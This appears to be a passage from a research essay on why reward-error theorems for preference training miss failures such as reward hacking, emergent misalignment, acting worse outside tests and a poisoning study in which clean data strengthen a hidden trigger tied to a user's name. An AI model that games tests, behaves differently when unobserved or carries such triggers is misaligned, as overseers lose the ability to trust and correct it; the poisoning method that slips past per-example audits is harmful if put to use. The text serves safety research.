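Grading only the final result also has a weakness, because it does not measure the intentions a model states in its reasoning. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* argues that a model can learn to cheat from labels that contain no mistakes. In the paper's analysis of the model's reasoning, 32% of the traces stated an intention to pass the tests.

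### Training data with effects elsewhere

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. If the change is harmful, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. In a harmless example, GPT-4.1 adopted the manner of someone from the 19th century on topics unrelated to birds after fine-tuning on a dataset of obsolete American bird names from the 1830s. A theorem that bounds the average reward on questions about birds does not bound the reward on those topics.

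*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that the effect of such data can depend on what else is in the training set. The researchers had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them came from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users to the training set, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

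They explain this with a simple regression model. In the original 5,000 examples, the task and the name always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them predicts German. Suppose the model represents the task with a feature of size 3 and the name with a feature of size 1. The smallest weights that fit the data attribute 90% of the effect to the task and 10% to the name, so mentioning Michael in an unrelated conversation does little. The ordinary lists show that the task alone does not predict German, so the weights must then attribute the whole effect to the name.

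The same happened with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, each paired with an instruction that asked for it, a technique meant to stop the habit from spreading. When trained only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time under that instruction, a rate similar to an untrained model's. When the cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction did not change.

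In the German experiment, adding clean data cut the share of poisoned examples from 100% to 4.8%. SquareχPO's bound for corrupted labels contains the square root of that share, which falls from 1 to 0.22. The guarantee would therefore improve while the hidden behaviour grew from nothing to 72%. This can happen because the bound concerns only the training task, and the lists of numbers produced for that task were fine. Clarke and colleagues trained on example responses rather than comparisons, so it is an open question how strongly preference training shows the effect.

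No label in the German experiment was wrong, and the examples had no effect on their own, so methods such as Trim-K, which evaluate each example by the effect of changing its label, have nothing to detect. Clarke and colleagues draw the same conclusion about safety checks that audit or filter training data in isolation.

### Which failures a larger set could include

The table sorts these failures by whether a theorem of the usual kind could account for them. "Not expressible" means that no error in a reward over single responses describes the failure, however large the set of errors the theorem considers.

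| Failure | What the theorems leave out | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward overrates responses that are rare in the data | Nothing | Inside the set |
| Total failure on 1% of prompts | Any limit for individual prompts | Inside the set, and allowed by the bound |
| Rare, enormous errors in the learned reward | Errors without a bound | Inside if the set were enlarged |
| Losses beyond the cap | The size of the loss | Inside if the set were enlarged |
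| An agent cheats on its own | Long runs and their side effects | Inside if the set were enlarged |
| Worse behaviour outside tests | Prompts that the model can tell from tests | Inside if the set were enlarged |
| Narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere | Prompts unlike the training data | Inside if the set were enlarged |
| Cheating spreads between agents | Prompts that depend on other responses | Not expressible |
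| A model takes a real system for a simulation | Facts missing from the prompt | Not expressible |
| Reasoning leaves out shortcuts | The relation between different responses | Not expressible |
| Clean data strengthen poisoned data | Interactions between training examples | Not expressible |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, a developer who could add the missing facts to the prompt would place the mistaken simulation higher in the table.

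These failures do not make the theorems mathematically wrong. The theorems address how much reward a policy can lose because people made only a limited number of comparisons, and they were not meant to stop agents from copying each other's cheats. But valid proofs can still cause trouble when they are applied to systems they don't cover, as happened when stability proofs for adaptive controllers were used on plants with dynamics that the proofs had left out.

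The defenders can also point out that the framework extends to the worst cases without new theory, because a bound on the average already implies one for them. If the comparator is at least as good as the policy on every prompt, the average gap on the worst 1% of prompts is at most 100 times the overall gap. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 on those prompts this way requires an overall gap of 0.001, which takes 10,000 times as many comparisons as an overall gap of 0.1.

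Sequential models could cover more of the failures in the table. They represent an agent's situation at each step, which can include other agents' messages and the state of the files it works on. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan have proposed penalising changes in how often an agent reaches each situation, because a penalty on changes in its individual actions can be small even when those changes lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues caution that KL divergence has the same weakness against heavy-tailed errors whether it compares situations or actions.
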